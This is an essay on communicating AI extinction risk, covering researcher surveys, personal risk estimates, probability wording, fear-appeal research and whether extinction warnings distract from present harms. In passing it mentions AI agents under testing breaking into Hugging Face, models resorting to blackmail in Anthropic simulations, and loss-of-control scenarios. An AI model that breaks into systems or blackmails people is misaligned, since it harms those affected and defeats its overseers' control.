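In 2023 Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told an audience that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct from our inability to control AI. BroBible quoted him under the headline *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, which left out the 10% figure. Max Tegmark repeated the claim in Time without the part about control, according to Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10%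 risk*.

The number comes from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The group wrote to 4,271 researchers, and 738 responded. Of those, 162 received the version of the question about inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, so roughly 80 people gave 10% or more.

Critics attacked the sample size. Upcarta describes 162 answers from 4,271 invitations as a response rate of 4%, and Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* calls the claim simply false. The 4% figure is unfair because AI Impacts chose at random which respondents saw the question. The others had not refused to answer it. In total, 738 people responded to the survey, a rate of 17%, and a random 162 of them can represent the rest to within about eight percentage points.

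The claim has worse faults. It omits "disempowerment", which narrows a broad category to extinction alone. It relies on the wording that produced the highest answers, though the median answer was 5% among the 149 people who saw the general wording that year. It also presents the respondents' views as those of the whole profession.

Harris was still closer to the truth than his harshest critics allowed. The 2022 survey also included a question about whether the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 48% of respondents gave that at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it no chance. An accurate version of his sentence would be only a little longer and still worrying: "About half of the researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably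 bad."

### The results published in September 2026

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general extinction question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 1,489 people answered, and their mean was 18.2%. Of these, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Harris's "half" thus has better support now than when he first used it, as long as the speaker adds "or similarly severe disempowerment" and "of those who responded".

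Announcing that researchers' fear has doubled would be misleading. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few change their minds. If two of the ten invented researchers moved from 5% to 10%, the median would double to 10%, but the mean would rise only from 15.9% to 16.9%. The real mean rose by about two percentage points.

The answers were also old by the time they were published. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they can't be cited as the field's reaction to that incident. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts used to choose whom to invite.

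A high estimate of the risk does not imply support for a particular policy. When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose faster than now, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current speed. A high estimate also does not mean that researchers worry most about extinction. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That result is compatible with high estimates of the risk, because a person can put the chance of a disaster at 10% and still spend more time worrying about problems that already exist.

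### Personal numbers

"P(doom)" is informal shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes figures from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (LeCun). Such numbers are easy to remember and make disagreement obvious, but they are hard to compare because people use the same shorthand for different events.

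Several current and former researchers at AI companies gave estimates of the risk from AI in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists the last two estimates and notes that they rest on different assumptions.

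The "if" in Williams's estimate is easily lost. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance of catastrophe without regulation, a 10% chance with it, and a 60% chance that governments will regulate. Their overall estimate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%. A newspaper that printed only "70%" would roughly double that estimate. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) used a similar condition when they asked people attending a talk at Harvard to answer on the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range. Kestin and Soares warn against comparing this directly with the researchers' 5%, because their question added a condition and the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

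Two estimates can also give the same probability for different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports Hinton's 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, alongside a 10% estimate from more than 270 experts. The experts estimated the chance of over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards. A very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could meet that definition. Readers who remember only "10%" from both will think the experts confirmed Hinton's estimate.

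International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton telling the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". A report that gives the figure without the second remark makes him sound surer of it than he is.

Professional forecasters can also misstate what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this as a plain probability and reworded it after criticism. An expert could answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that every panellist will choose the rapid scenario, or because they are certain that the result will be ambiguous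 and 23% of the panel will choose it.

Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models were probably trained on the surveys and the debate about them. Someone who asks three chatbots and gets 8%, 10% and 12% may believe that independent judges agree, even though human experts' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 100%.

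### Words on a fixed scale

Many speakers avoid numbers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Someone could use that phrase for a risk of 1% or 40%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines the words it uses for likelihood. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. A separate scale describes confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This is useful because planning for a 5% risk calculated from thousands of past cases is very different from planning for a 5% risk that somebody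 guessed.

Readers do not reliably learn the scale. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson gave sentences from IPCC reports to 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. People consistently placed the words closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, interpreting "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning, and the pattern was much the same in every language.

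This error can weaken both reassurances and warnings about AI. A scientist who calls extinction "very unlikely" to reassure people may leave them imagining a chance well above 10%, and one who calls an AI-assisted cyberattack "very likely" may give a weaker warning than intended. Writing "very unlikely (less than 10%)" adds only three words. It also prevents confusion between scales. Kestin and Soares labelled 5–20% "unlikely" on their answer form and 20–40% "possible but unlikely", and neither label matches the IPCC's scale.

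A scale like this works best when experts roughly agree. The middle 90% of answers to AI Impacts' question would range from "exceptionally unlikely" to "likely", so an author who picked one of those terms would hide most of the field's opinion.

### Setting out the evidence and the disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and his colleagues wrote for policymakers, sets out the evidence for each risk, the gaps in that evidence and where experts disagree. For example, they judged that AI systems were not yet capable of escaping control, but added that experts differ widely on how likely such an outcome is. The report gives no overall probability of catastrophe.

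Readers can check a judgement about current systems against events such as the Hugging Face break-in, but it is much harder to say how the break-in should change somebody's 10% estimate of the risk. However, an official dividing a budget still has to decide how large the danger is, and "experts disagree" could describe a split between 1% and 3% or one between 0% and 70%. The report's approach would be more useful if it also gave the spread of survey answers and the caveats about who answered.

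### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Speakers often leave out their doubts because they fear that people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read about subjects such as immigration or global warming. Some saw a figure on its own, some saw it with a numerical range, and others with a sentence saying that it was uncertain.

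People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. Kerr and colleagues (2023) extended the work to 12 countries and again found that a numerical range did little harm to trust. So "between 5% and 15%" is probably safer to say than "about 10%, although this is uncertain", and it gives the audience more information.

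These experiments are only partly relevant to AI. They mostly used fairly narrow ranges for figures that could in principle be measured, such as how many people had moved to a country, whereas uncertainty about AI catastrophe is largely disagreement between experts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that disagreement among experts was the kind of uncertainty most likely to have bad effects on audiences, while ranges usually had neutral or good ones. A speaker who says "my colleagues' answers run from 0% to 70%" may well lose some trust. But the statement is accurate, and audiences have more reason to feel misled if they discover the disagreement later.

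### False precision

Some critics think that nobody should put numbers on these risks. An insurer who says that a house has a 0.3% chance of burning down this year has records of many similar houses, but nobody has records of civilisations that built superintelligence. A figure such as 10% looks like the insurer's and seems just as authoritative, although it may be little more than a feeling. If a change of format can lower people's answers by a factor of almost a million, as Karger and his colleagues found, it is fair to doubt that people had a definite probability in mind before someone asked.

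This is a good argument against decimal points and against treating a survey median as a measurement, but a weaker one for using words instead. Christiano's "meaningful risk" is no better founded than a number would be, and it conceals how much he and his listeners may differ. Two officials can agree that a risk is "real" and not understand why one wants a research grant and the other wants to halt an industry. If they had said 0.1% and 30%, they would have known that they disagreed about the probability.

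Grace argues in the FAQ that a government that regulates AI, or decides not to, is already relying on some view of the danger, and that leaving the view unstated does not make it better founded. She also thinks that even unreliable guesses can refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. This is the safest use of the surveys, because it requires only that many researchers gave answers well above zero.

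Nobody can check the calibration of extinction forecasts in time to use the result, but people can check how well the same forecasters do on nearer questions. In a survey that began in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. A bad record on such questions would be a reason to give someone's extinction forecasts less weight, whether frightening or reassuring, though a good record would not prove those forecasts right, because extinction depends on much more than the length of software tasks.

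## What frightening messages do to an audience

A 10% chance of human extinction is frightening even when the speaker explains where the number came from. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly to find out whether they make people give up smoking, drive more carefully or get vaccinated. A fear appeal is a message meant to change beliefs or behaviour by describing a threat. Its typical form, according to *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, is "if you do not do this, something very bad will happen". Many warnings about AI describe the threat but don't recommend anything the listener could do.

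### The extended parallel process model

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, still one of the most widely used accounts of how fear appeals work. In her model, people who hear a warning make two judgements, one after the other.

People who receive a frightening message first judge the threat. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* divides this judgement into severity (how bad it would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). People who find the threat trivial or remote lose interest. The others then judge efficacy, meaning whether the remedy works and whether they could carry it out.

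How people respond to a frightening message depends on whether they feel threatened and whether they see a workable remedy. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes two responses. People who feel threatened control the danger by acting if they see a workable remedy within reach. If they see none, they control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or rejecting the message.

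Suppose a company warns its accounts clerks that criminals are cloning executives' voices to request urgent transfers. A clerk can see that the fraud would be expensive, that it could happen to her, and that hanging up and ringing the executive back would expose it. She will probably ring back. Now suppose somebody tells her there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone. The threat could hardly be more severe, but nothing she does that afternoon will noticeably reduce it, so Witte's model predicts that she will change the subject.

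Psychologists noticed such reactions long before Witte. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953: not paying attention, becoming hostile toward the person giving the warning, and avoiding the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat.

This list is easy to misuse. Someone who calls an AI researcher an alarmist may be controlling their fear, or may have looked at the evidence and found it weak, and an observer can't easily tell which. Campaigners who assume that every sceptic is in denial won't learn when they have overstated something.

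### How well fear appeals work

The main test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that combined results from 248 samples in 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. In each experiment, some people received a frightening message and others received a milder one or none.

The frightening messages had a small but fairly certain effect. On average, they moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what they recommended (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had received the frightening message would be more persuaded about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

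The average effect was 0.43 for messages that included an efficacy statement and 0.21 for messages that did not. Messages that named a remedy therefore had about twice the effect, as Witte's model predicts. Fear without a remedy did not backfire on average, though some versions of the theory predict that it will. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired.

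The benefit of naming a remedy is less certain than those two averages suggest, because messages that name one may differ from the rest in other ways. Individual experiments also disagree. When Wong and Cappella (2009) tested 555 people, the frightening message had no effect in the low-efficacy version and a large effect (0.81) in the high-efficacy version. Wurtele and Maddux (1987) found their largest effect with a message that had no efficacy statement, but they had only 40 people in each comparison.

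In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages were about as persuasive as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). This estimate is rough, but it should discourage anyone from changing "could kill millions" to "will kill everyone" for effect.

None of these results show that audiences ended up with accurate beliefs. The meta-analysis counts a fear appeal as effective if people moved towards its recommendation, whether or not the danger was real. One of the largest effects in the collection (1.66) comes from a 1974 experiment in which Smart and Fejer warned people about a fictional drug. Their warnings about marijuana had effects slightly below zero, among both users and non-users. People could presumably weigh the marijuana warnings against what they already knew, which they couldn't do with a fictional drug. Nobody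 has experience of superintelligence either, so audiences may find it hard to resist a frightening claim about it, whether or not it is true.

Researchers still argue about whether fear appeals are worth using, partly because attitudes are much easier to measure than actions. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back to the 1960s and cites critics who think they work only in very rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study had measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Even if fear appeals do not backfire on average, a single message can. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which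 pictures of sick children increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

### Applying health research to AI

A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer, whatever other smokers do. Someone who worries about superintelligence has no comparable way to protect herself, because her safety depends on what companies and governments do and on remedies that nobody has yet tried on the necessary scale.

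Most of the evidence in the meta-analysis comes from cases like the smoker's. Of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify, 202 concerned health and 43 did not. The average effects were nearly the same (0.28 and 0.31), which is mildly reassuring, but many of the 43 probably also dealt with things people do to protect themselves, such as driving safely. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with an interval from almost zero (0.02) to 0.45.

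One old experiment in the collection, by Powell in 1965, did vary who was in danger, comparing a threat to the listener's family with a threat to the nation. The family threat had a large effect (0.84) and the national one had practically none (0.01), which raises the worry that messages about a threat to all of humanity might also have little effect. But each comparison involved fewer than 30 people, so I would not base a campaign on it.

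Another difference is how long the effect has to last. In about 80% of the samples, the researchers measured it on the same day people received the message. That may be enough for a message that asks people to book a vaccination, but public concern about AI may have to last for years before it produces a law.

Other differences could make AI warnings more effective. Fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-off actions (0.43) as for repeated ones (0.21), and signing a petition or writing to a legislator is a one-off action. Campaigners also often want people only to support a policy, and attitudes are easier to change than habits.

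The health findings should apply best to fraud and other present harms that people can do something about. Dolores Albarracín, a co-author of the meta-analysis, advised against relying on fear alone and said that teaching people the skills they need would probably work better in most contexts (Medical Xpress, *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all*, 2015). A company can have its clerks practise ringing back to verify a request, but it is much harder to say what an ordinary person should practise to prevent extinction.

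### A climate experiment in 63 countries

Climate change is a better comparison because, as with AI risk, one person can do little about it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message, which described the consequences of climate change to provoke negative emotions. The control group read a passage of literature instead.

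The researchers then measured four things:

- **Belief** that climate change is real and serious, from 0 to 100.
- **Policy support**, such as for carbon taxes, also from 0 to 100.
- **Sharing**, meaning whether people were willing to post a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media.
- **Effort**, which they measured with a dull task. People could search up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

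The doom-and-gloom message raised willingness to share more than any of the other 10 approaches, by 12.1% compared with the control group. Other approaches did the most for belief and policy support, though the gains were small. Making climate change feel closer in time and place raised belief by 2.3 points, and writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised policy support by 2.6 points.

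The frightening message appeared to reduce effort, since people who had seen it completed fewer pages. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider two explanations. People who have just read about an overwhelming problem may feel helpless and think a few trees are pointless, which resembles the second route in Witte's model. Or they may have run out of patience, because the approaches that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time, but the experiment can't settle which explanation is right.

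The effect also depended on what people already believed. The frightening message appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, but it increased willingness to share even among sceptics.

This is a problem for anyone who judges a warning by how far it spreads. A campaigner who tests several messages about AI and keeps the most shared one might well choose the most frightening, without learning whether it won or lost support for the policy. Expertise may not help much, since in a linked study neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict how the 11 approaches would affect tree planting.

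Climate change is only a loose parallel for AI risk. Participants' average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, and most had probably heard about the subject for years. Many people have no settled view of AI risk, which could make them easier to persuade or more like the doubters whose policy support fell.

### An experiment with a "Doomsday" packet

There is much less direct evidence about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it.

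Ninety-seven of them read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. All three had already been published, and the researchers did not edit the wording to make it more or less frightening.

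Afterwards, on five-point scales, the readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower and their trust in safety testing 0.32 points lower. The evidence for both changes was strong. Even for trust in testing, where it was weaker, the data were about 37 times as probable if there had been a change as if there had been none. Readers did not change their minds about who is responsible when AI causes harm or whether AI will replace human workers. The result for loss of control was inconclusive.

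These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, so on their own they can't separate the packet's effect from the effect of answering questions twice. However, Hou and colleagues also published average answers for people who read neutral articles. The researchers did not compare these with the Doomsday readers' answers, so I did. People who read neutral articles became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society and slightly more trusting of testing. The two groups differed by about half a point on each question, which makes it more likely that the packet caused the change.

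The same comparison may explain the puzzling result on loss of control. After the reading, the researchers used bolder statements than before, including one that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the others. The packet may therefore have raised concern about losing control, with the bolder statements hiding the increase. This check is rough because the neutral articles covered different topics, and because the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed far more people from some groups than from others.

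### Human-like descriptions of AI

The experiment was mainly meant to test critics' common complaint that anthropomorphic language, which describes AI systems as if they were human, leads readers to overestimate what the systems can do and feeds both hype and fear.

Hou and colleagues took neutral articles about language models and recommendation systems (the software that suggests films or products) and wrote two versions of each with the same facts. Where one version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other says "the mechanisms behind them".

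The wording made little difference. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether readers thought AI would match human teachers. In a single sitting, what an article reports probably matters more than whether its verbs suggest that the technology has a mind.

The verbs could still do harm, because people read about AI for years and small effects could build up. The researchers also didn't vary the wording of the frightening articles, where it might matter most. Readers could get quite different ideas of the danger from "the model decided to blackmail an executive" and "the model produced a blackmail message in a simulation."

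### The Harvard audience

The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares also measured how people's answers changed after they heard a warning in person. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes in March 2026. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

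Their median estimate of the risk from largely unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, but 61% of the 89 did not change their answer, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. As in AI Impacts' latest survey, a modest shift in the answers moved the median a long way, here from the middle of one answer range to the middle of the next.

The shift was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to prove that experts resist such talks, but across the whole audience, the less people had known, the more their estimates tended to rise.

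I find the change in confidence more worrying. After an hour on a question that divides specialists, people across the audience felt surer of their answers. Confidence rose most among those with little previous knowledge, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Hearing the arguments for the first time is a reasonable cause to revise an estimate but a weaker one to feel certain about it, especially when the only guest was an author with a strong view.

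Besides its self-selected audience, the study had no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper, which acknowledges most of these limits. The raw changes are plausible, but you can't infer much from them about how the same talk would affect a random group of voters.

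Both this survey and the Doomsday experiment found that people can become more worried about AI in about an hour. Neither asked people whether they felt afraid, helpless or tired of the subject, and neither checked what people did next or whether their views had changed back a month later. The results therefore can't show whether that worry leads to action or avoidance.

### Whether losing trust in safety testing is a mistake

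The Doomsday readers' loss of trust in safety testing could be good or bad. Testing is one of the main remedies that companies and governments offer, so people who lose faith in it may conclude that nothing can be done, which in Witte's terms is a loss of efficacy. But if the readers had trusted testing too much, they have corrected a mistake.

The second reading has some merit. The questions were about how far testing can prevent problems such as harmful use, false statements and unexpected outcomes, and no honest expert would claim that it prevents them all. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, so a test can even lead to an accident.

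However, the packet contained an example of testing that worked. Anthropic's researchers learned about the blackmail by putting models through artificial scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. A reader could reasonably conclude that testing finds dangers but does not remove them. It would go too far to conclude that testing is useless, but an average on a five-option scale can't distinguish between these two conclusions.

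A better experiment would give all participants the same frightening facts and give a randomly chosen half an account of possible remedies and their limits as well. The researchers would then ask participants about their trust in today's tests and support for stricter ones, and give them a chance to act, such as by writing to a legislator. If trust fell while support and letters rose, the warning would have made people more demanding, but if all three fell, it would have made them give up.

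Until somebody runs that experiment, speakers have to rely on the health research, which gives them a fairly good reason to mention a remedy, as long as the remedy is real. Telling an audience that a new testing law would make superintelligence safe may keep people hopeful, but it is complacent if the evidence doesn't support the claim. An accurate speaker could say that tests have exposed dangerous behaviour in AI models, that tests will miss some of it, and that voters can ask their representatives whether independent testers are allowed to examine the models.

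## Present harms, extinction, or both

Many critics object to warnings about extinction from AI because they think these draw concern away from present harms such as biased decisions and fraud. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. Some campaigners who fear extinction also avoid mentioning it, because they expect to win more support by talking about jobs and children.

### Who thinks extinction is a distraction

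In a 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the editorial's two main complaints, that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to develop AI and that it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. The editorial ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "actual risks", a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. If there is a 5% chance that AI causes extinction, that is also an actual risk, so the contrast assumes the point in dispute.

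Other critics come from very different parts of the AI world. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks it very unlikely that AI will destroy humanity, and says dwelling on the idea takes attention from more important things. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls such talk a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. But Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted people to give current problems their full attention, so at least one large AI company did not seem to think it gained from talk of extinction.

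*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries' fear of extinction attracts investment in AI, while people in poorer countries suffer harms that get less attention, such as the disinformation that Kenya experienced even before today's language models. It also reports a milder view from the UK House of Lords, which said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

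The worry predates ChatGPT. One researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence have "wonderful stories" that make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

Swoboda and his co-authors break the distraction argument into two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more investment in AI, more influence for technology executives and laws that focus on future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For investment, they find neither step well supported. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Extra money could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute,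 which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning. It shows that critics haven't proved the distraction argument, though they could still be right.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, and preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with opening lines, on one of three topics: AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

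The first experiment, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the main effects of reading the catastrophe headlines.

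| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
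| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects existed, three or four P values would fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance, so the adjusted values account for the number of tests.

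The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Whichever headlines people had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

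The exception is the May experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result only just misses the cut-off for statistical significance, so it should not be ignored, but the larger June experiment did not replicate it. The June P value before adjustment was 0.45, which implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a true fall of 0.42 would be surprising. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance.

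The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi summarize as no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

### Competition for space, money and time

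People can rate both extinction and biased hiring at 9 out of 10, but newspapers have limited space to cover them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that extinction risk distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it does so in political agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

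Suppose a legislative committee holds six days of hearings on AI a year, all on present harms, until a warning about extinction persuades it to spend two days on superintelligence. If the total stays at six, present harms get four days. If the warning makes AI seem important enough for nine days of hearings, present harms get seven. Whether the warning distracts from present harms therefore depends on how much the total grows, which an experiment that shows people five headlines once can't measure. Researchers would have to count articles, grants and hearing days before and after bursts of extinction coverage.

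A single exposure to headlines about extinction cannot show how years of them affect people. Polls offer a rough check. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same ranking. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* reported that about eight in ten Americans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Fear of extinction has not visibly replaced other fears, though nobody knows what these polls would have found without the warnings.

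### The Seismic message test

Even if warning about extinction doesn't distract people, it may be a poor way to get them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached that conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* after testing 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

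The study used best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything very important.

Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 showings, so a person saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average. Across all 1,063 people, each message appeared about 3,540 times. A simple score for a message is:

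(times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

If people chose a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, its score would be 700 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.2. Scores can range from −1 to 1. People choose one best and one worst message in each question, so the scores of all the messages average about zero.

The message about jobs came first and the one about children second. The message about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and people more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract and the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* both say it was the lowest "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

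The scores only show how the messages compare with each other. Someone might be willing to sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages and still rank extinction last because the others, such as those about children, moved her slightly more. Each theme also had only three messages. One line about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" scored so badly that it pulled down the mental health theme, which would otherwise have averaged about zero. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

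Results like these also depend on which concerns are on the list. When Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and reasoning, compared 16 concerns about AI, the most worrying were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

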